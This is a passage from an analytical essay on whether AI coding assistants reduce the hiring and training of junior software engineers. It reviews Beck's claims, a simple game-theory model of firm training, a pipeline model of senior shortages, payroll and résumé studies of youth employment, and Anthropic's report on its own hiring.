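The weak part of Beck's argument is the figures of 24 and 9 months. Both come from Beck's own observation of juniors who use AI well, and the post doesn't say how many there were or how Beck measured when they became profitable. Majors, writing in 2024, estimated six months to a year without any help from AI, which would leave a much shorter unprofitable period for AI to reduce. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, sponsored the post, and Beck sells advice to engineering leaders on how to make such bets.

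Beck's condition is that firms must manage juniors "for learning, not production" and spend the hours that AI saves on questions such as how else the code could have worked, which many firms won't do. The experiments are some evidence that this matters, since beginners who simply let the AI write the code learned less. A firm that hires juniors because of the nine-month figure and then fills the saved time with more tickets may get people who look productive after nine months but can't repair the program when it breaks.

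Beck's argument doesn't require an assistant that learns, because the gain comes from the AI's existing knowledge and from what managers do with the time. However, faster training has a drawback for the firm. Garicano and Rayo's 2016 draft notes that it makes the novice more productive but leaves the expert with less left to teach as a reason for the novice to stay.

### Does any firm have a reason to train alone?

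People who expect a shortage of senior engineers often add that no single firm can prevent it, because every firm wants the industry to have trained engineers but would prefer that other firms train them.

Suppose there are two firms, and training a junior costs either one 60 after subtracting the value of the junior's work. Once trained, the engineer is worth 100 more than their pay to whichever firm employs them. Some of the trained engineers then move to the other firm.

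| What the firms do | If half of trained engineers move | If three in ten move |
|---|---|---|
| Both train | 40 each | 40 each |
| Only one trains | −10 for that firm, 50 for the other | 10 for that firm, 30 for the other |
| Neither trains | 0 each | 0 each |

When half the engineers move, each firm does better by not training, whatever the other does. Both end up with nothing, although each would have had 40 if both had trained. When three in ten move, each firm does better by training, even if the other doesn't. In this example, a firm gains by training alone whenever 100 times the share of engineers who stay is more than the cost of training.

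If AI takes over the simple work and raises the net cost of a junior from 60 to 75, it becomes unprofitable for a firm to train alone even when only three in ten juniors leave. If Beck is right and AI instead halves the cost to 30, training alone is profitable even when half of them leave. So the claim that no firm will train alone holds only at some costs.

The example assumes that a senior is worth more than their pay. In Becker's competitive market the two are equal, so no firm pays for general training. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) reviewed the theory and evidence and found that firms in less perfect markets do pay for it. One reason is that pay often rises less than skill does. If training makes an engineer worth 50 more and raises their pay by 20, the employer keeps the other 30 for as long as the engineer stays. The retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied fits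 this, since it paid the better-taught engineers about the same as the others.

Older data from outside software point the same way. *Do Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* (1988) compares pay with productivity, net of training costs, in jobs whose skills were useful at other firms. In the first two years, productivity grew four to five times as fast as pay. If employers had paid none of the training costs, new workers would have started on lower pay and had larger rises. Some of the skills may have been less portable than employers said, but that explained only part of the difference. The paper also notes that minimum wages and union contracts keep starting pay up, but these hardly apply to programmers.

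Firm-specific knowledge gives employers another reason to train juniors. Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002), in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, show that an employer invests more in general skills when it can also teach skills that only it needs. Software companies have many such skills to teach, because a large codebase takes months to understand and that knowledge is worth little elsewhere.

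An assistant that learned from its users could weaken this reason. If it learned a company's codebase and the reasons behind its design, a senior hired from outside might become useful within days, and engineers trained in-house would lose some of their advantage. Nobody has tested this, and today's agent memories hold far too little to make it possible. This is one of the few ways such an assistant might hurt juniors more than a fixed one.

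Singh and colleagues add competition for recruits. Many firms set pay by fixed salary bands, so they can't simply outbid each other, but they can offer jobs in which people learn more. The risk of losing workers reduces training when workers care little about learning, as Becker predicted, but doesn't always do so when they care a great deal about it. Two identical firms can then behave differently, with one training people and the other hiring from the shared pool.

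This is encouraging for the industry but less so for beginners. In the model, firms that compete in this way may shift their effort from the least skilled workers to the most skilled of those the AI still outperforms, because skill is worth more in the labour market at that level. A firm could therefore have an excellent reputation for developing its people without hiring anyone straight from university.

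A shortage of seniors would also raise their pay, giving juniors more reason to invest in their own skills. But if it takes seven years to become a competent senior, beginners hired once the shortage is obvious won't help fill it for seven years.

Garicano suggests sharing the cost, for example through training schemes that competing firms fund together. Singapore's SkillsFuture programme already refunds up to 90% of wages while firms deliver certified training. A refund that large would cut the cost in the two-firm example so much that training alone would be profitable even if most of the engineers left. Rayo mentions apprentices accepting lower pay for a time after their training, and government grants and loans, but thinks all of these are expensive for the apprentice or society.

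Better preparation before the first job might cost less. Rayo suggests that universities teach general principles, so that graduates can already add something to what the AI does alone. In the model, this means universities provide the free part of training that firms would otherwise have to give beginners. It would help most where the ratio is low and the free part is large.

Any subsidy has to pay for something an official can check, but outsiders can't easily inspect tacit knowledge, which is also Ide's reason why novices can't borrow for their training. A junior who spent a year working through hard problems with a good senior could hold the same certificate as one who spent it accepting an agent's changes.

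## What has happened to junior hiring

Firms can keep hiring beginners even when they have good economic reasons to stop, so the models need to be checked against employment records. In American records, the number of young programmers has fallen since 2022, but the cause is much less clear.

### From a smaller intake to a shortage of seniors

People enter the pipeline as juniors, train for some years, become seniors, and leave at every stage for other work or retirement. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, write the accounts of any group of workers as

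*E*ₜ₊₁ = *E*ₜ + *H*ₜ − *S*ₜ + *A*ₜ

*E* is the number employed, *H* the number hired and *S* the number who quit or lose their jobs. *A* mostly covers people who age into or out of the group. The number of programmers aged 22 to 25 can therefore fall without anyone losing a job, if firms don't replace the ones who turn 26.

Suppose an industry hires 1,000 juniors at the start of every year, each takes seven years to become a senior, and 5% of all programmers leave each year. About 700 of each intake become seniors, and the industry settles at roughly 6,000 juniors and 14,000 seniors. Then firms halve junior hiring. In year 10 they notice that seniors are scarce and go back to hiring 1,000.

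| Year | New juniors | All juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 4,200 | 14,000 |
| 6 | 500 | 3,000 | 14,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 12,700 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 11,200 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 12,600 |

The number of seniors doesn't change for six years, even though half the juniors are gone. Hiring more juniors in year 10 doesn't raise the number of seniors until year 17, by which time it has fallen by a fifth. In year 30 it is still 10% below its starting level.

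The figures are invented, and the industry might need fewer seniors by 2030. But if Majors is right that a senior takes about seven years to develop, hiring fewer juniors in 2023 won't reduce the number of seniors until about then. Nobody can observe a shortage yet, so all the evidence so far is about entry into the profession.

### Payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to track the employment of millions of American workers by age and occupation. Richardson's *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data* gives their figures for software developers. In July 2025, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was 20% below its late 2022 peak. The number aged 26 to 30 had hardly changed, and the number in older groups had grown. Employment of young customer service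 workers had fallen by nearly 11%, while employment of home health aides, whose work AI barely affects, had grown at every age.

People still quote the 20% as if it were current, as Seldo (2026) does in *A proposal*, a programmer's post about hiring juniors. It is easily confused with a newer figure of 19%, which compares young workers' employment across all occupations, grouped by exposure to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

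About half of that shortfall is therefore growth that didn't happen, which counts as a loss only if the exposed jobs would otherwise have grown like nursing or building work. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

Exposure here means what AI could do, not what firms use it for. The measure by Eloundou and colleagues counts a task in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as half if the model would need extra software. By that measure, Anthropic's labour market study puts 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations within a model's reach. Nearly all programming is exposed, so there is no large group of unexposed programmers to compare with the rest.

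Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. Employment of young people fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help with it. It fell where the work relies on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced people grew where the work relies on tacit knowledge, the kind that makes someone a senior engineer. Firms seem to want that tacit knowledge more than before while hiring fewer of the people who would go on to acquire it.

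The researchers call the results descriptive and list several weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

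The most serious weakness concerns employers' overall hiring, since firms with many young workers in exposed jobs may have been cutting back on everyone. The researchers also make estimates that allow for this. After improvements to the data, those estimates still had the same direction, but they depended more on the details of the calculation.

### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) examines whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring, which data on occupations can't show. It uses the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work.

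Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors in the same firms, which rules out causes that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. They also compared firms that adopted AI with other firms, which rules out causes that affected juniors equally everywhere. Junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, and the gap reached about 10% after six quarters. The gap came more from slower hiring than from dismissals.

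The gap could still come from anything else that hit juniors particularly hard at firms that advertise for AI integrators. Many of these firms are probably technology companies that hired a lot of graduates during the pandemic and would have hired fewer in 2023 anyway. The gap could also be understated, because a firm whose programmers all use Copilot counts as a non-adopter if it never advertised for an integrator.

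The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that assistants were already doing juniors' work. The six quarters from the start of 2023 end in mid-2024, when the tools were autocomplete and chat, and Majors was complaining about executives who had decided that AI would soon replace juniors. Those executives may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. That would still be an effect of AI, but it would have had little to do with what assistants could do at the time.

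### Four other causes

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. A junior is a long-term investment, so high rates should discourage hiring juniors more than seniors, who are useful sooner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked, and that it remains even when they account for how sensitive different jobs are to rates. Meng and Chen, using a cruder measure in other data, could not rule out interest rates as an explanation.

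Some of the later fall could also be a return to normal after technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022. But by November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, and the later decline took them below it. According to Northeastern University's *Big tech quietly stopped hiring junior coders and the data proves it*, the investment firm SignalFire found that twelve large technology companies hired about 65% fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019, before the boom, while their hiring of engineers was down by only 11%. A company that hired too many people in 2021 might still hire fewer than usual for a few years, but it is harder to see why it would cut almost only entry-level hiring.

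The third candidate is a change in American tax law. From 2022, companies had to spread the cost of developing software over five years instead of deducting it at once. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on American developers had made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. This gave companies a reason to employ fewer programmers, but it applied to seniors' pay as well as juniors', and Congress restored the immediate deduction for American development work in 2025. The tax change also can't explain the fall among customer service workers, and the gap in the ADP data remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

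The last possible explanation is remote work. Emanuel and colleagues found that juniors who sat apart from their teammates received less feedback, so a firm that works remotely has less reason to hire people who need teaching. But the gap also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work.

Each of these explanations accounts poorly for the fall on its own, but nobody has shown that they do so together. Leaving out computer occupations makes a general effect of AI more believable, but it doesn't show how much of the fall among young programmers came from AI and how much from a slump in their industry.

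### The same pattern in earlier recessions

Meng and Chen looked for the gap in public government records of employment by industry, state and age, and then checked whether it had appeared in earlier periods. They compared the year ending in autumn 2022 with the last quarter of 2025. The changes below are in log points, which are close to percentages when small. The last figure in the second row can be calculated from the others.

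| Age | Industries most exposed to AI | Other industries | Exposed minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −14.3 | +8.2 | −22.5 |
| 35–44 | +2.3 | about +7.0 | about −4.7 |

Exposed industries did worse for both age groups, but much worse for young workers. The difference between the last two numbers is −17.8, or a relative loss of about 16% for young workers in exposed industries. This loss is similar in size to the ADP figure and comes from an independent source.

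The same calculation gives −16.8 for the recession of 2001 and its aftermath, and −19.3 for that of 2008–09. There was no generative AI in either period. When firms stop hiring, the people who haven't yet been hired lose most, and this effect seems to be strong in the exposed industries. But in the earlier episodes employment in those industries fell for older workers too, while recently it seems to have held steady or grown a little. That fits a technology that replaces beginners better than it fits an ordinary slump, though the estimate for older workers is imprecise.

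Meng and Chen also used a monthly household survey. It showed a relative loss of about 12% in national totals, but almost none when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight. They conclude that young people's access to exposed jobs has probably weakened, but they do not attribute this to AI.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the deterioration even earlier. If it is right, some of the divergence after 2022 continues a trend that began before ChatGPT.

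### Studies that find little or no effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. But overall figures can hide a loss among young workers. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that employment of people under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8 log points. They make up about a quarter of workers in those occupations, so the loss reduces total employment there by only about 2 points, too little to stand out. Unemployment among young workers did not rise, which suggests that fewer were entering these occupations, not that more were losing their jobs.

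Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Meng and Chen, found no decline in early careers in Denmark that they could tie to a workplace's adoption of AI. They observed adoption, whereas in the payroll study it was inferred from occupation. Danish firms may respond differently from American ones, but if assistants were already replacing beginners wherever people used them, some sign of it should have appeared in Denmark too.

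Meng and Chen also cite Baird and colleagues, who found that firms adopting GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. This is the finding closest to the question of juniors and coding assistants, and it is the opposite of Hosseini and Lichtinger's. Growing firms may both buy Copilot and hire graduates, so Copilot may not have caused the hiring. The two studies may also have measured different uses of AI. Early Copilot made beginners faster, whereas firms that recruit integrators may be building systems to do beginners' tasks. Ide's model predicts more junior jobs in the first case and fewer in the second.

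A recovery in software jobs could help distinguish the effect of AI on junior hiring from that of the slump, because juniors should share in the recovery if the slump was the main problem. Listings grew between May 2025 and May 2026, but Seldo cites a recruiting firm's figure that 71% of the growth was for senior engineers. That suggests juniors got less than their share, though the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of listings was for seniors before. Listings also don't measure hires, and recruiters may advertise senior jobs repeatedly because they can't fill them.

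### Anthropic's own hiring

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), published by the company, draws on its economists' access to information that outsiders lack. It reports that junior posts made up a shrinking share of technical hiring as the company's use of agents grew. By August, the agents that employees directed themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to figures from the full report quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff.

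These are shares of a growing total. If Anthropic had hired 100 technical people in the first period, 27 of them junior, it would have had to hire 300 in the second for 9% to equal 27 juniors. The company tripled in size within a year and was still hiring more technical staff than before, so the number of juniors it hired may have fallen proportionally less than their share did.

The reasons are better documented at Anthropic than in any of the national data. The company's advertisements for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025, and by April its engineering and research teams were giving junior posts less priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams said AI had led them to hire fewer people. Most managers said they now looked for different skills. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told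 an interviewer that Anthropic wanted more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. A Chinese account of the company's report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, adds that the number of juniors grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work.

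Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives for the report. Anthropic sells the agents and was expected to list on the stock market within weeks, so a report that its product does the work of employees was also good publicity. I would not dismiss the figures for that reason, since Anthropic admits in the same report that none of its measures for staff address the slowdown in junior hiring. The bigger problem is that Anthropic is an unusual company. A firm that triples in a year may want people who can work unsupervised from the first week, whether or not it uses agents, and it can attract them more easily than most employers.

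Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention now limits what the agents can do. Even employees outside the technical teams would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In a firm like that, a senior who provides the four hours of help a junior needs each week has less time to read what the agents write.

### Firms that keep hiring beginners

Francisco Trindade, a vice president of engineering at the software company Braze, has heard the case against juniors from readers. They describe a senior who breaks a job into small tasks and a junior who passes each task, and then the reviewer's comments, to an AI tool. In *The Kids Are Really Alright*, Trindade (2026) agrees that nobody would need a junior for that and replies with a story about an intern.

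Customers had asked for a feature for years, but it never mattered to enough of them for the company to prioritize it. In summer 2026 the company gave it to an intern, who discussed the requirements with the product manager, wrote the design, agreed it with the team and changed the approach as problems came up. AI wrote much of the code. Trindade thinks the job was too small for a senior programmer but took too much judgement to leave to an agent, and that every team has jobs like it.

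It is one success, told by an executive who already believed in hiring juniors, and Trindade doesn't say how much of the team's time the intern used or what the intern could now do without AI. The argument also depends on agents continuing to lack that sort of judgement, which is risky to assume when new models arrive every few months. Still, the task was a good one for a learner. It had a real customer, and the intern had to make the decisions, whereas a fully specified ticket would have left almost none to make.

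Trindade (2026), in *The Kids Are Alright*, also gives reasons for hiring juniors that don't depend on the limits of AI. One of Trindade's earlier employers hired only seniors, because its system was complicated and juniors might break it. Managers struggled to get simple tasks done because everyone felt above doing them. The company began to take interns, and a few years later some were doing better than people hired as seniors. Experienced people eventually leave every firm, and a replacement from outside needs about six months to learn the system. Trindade also thinks that AI has made juniors cheaper to train, because it can explain the basics of a language or codebase that seniors used to explain.

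Some large companies have gone much further. According to Seldo, Shopify increased its internships from about 100 a year to more than 1,000, and Cloudflare set a target of 1,111 interns for 2026. Seldo thinks these programmes are partly a way to avoid a broken hiring process. Companies used to identify promising beginners with coding interviews, but those test work that agents now do, and companies have not agreed on a replacement. Hiring many interns and keeping the best is slow, and too expensive for small companies.

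If Seldo is right, junior hiring has fallen partly because firms can no longer tell which juniors are worth training, so they hire people with a track record instead. The Summer of Code mentors had the same difficulty with applicants' code. It would ease if firms found a better test, even if the assistants stayed as they are.

### Releases, corrections and the timing of the fall

For most of the period in which junior hiring fell, coding assistants kept few of their users' corrections from one session to the next. GitHub, for example, opened its memory feature to all paying customers only in January 2026. None of these studies can show whether the two facts are connected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, Meng and Chen compare industries, and Hosseini and Lichtinger compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. None of them recorded whether a firm's assistants learned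 from its engineers, and for most of those years hardly any assistants did.

The gap in the ADP records reached 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, an average increase of nearly half a point a month. Over the next eleven months it grew by four more points, or a little over a third of a point a month, so it widened no faster than before even though agents improved greatly. Recent models may have effects that don't show yet, since employment reacts slowly when it takes four years for everyone in the 22-to-25 group to be replaced. So far only Anthropic's account connects a fall in junior hiring to the spread of capable agents month by month, and it covers a single employer.

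Young programmers' employment began to fall in 2023 and 2024, when assistants retained almost nothing. If firms valued juniors because juniors improve when corrected and assistants don't, juniors' jobs should have been safest in those years.
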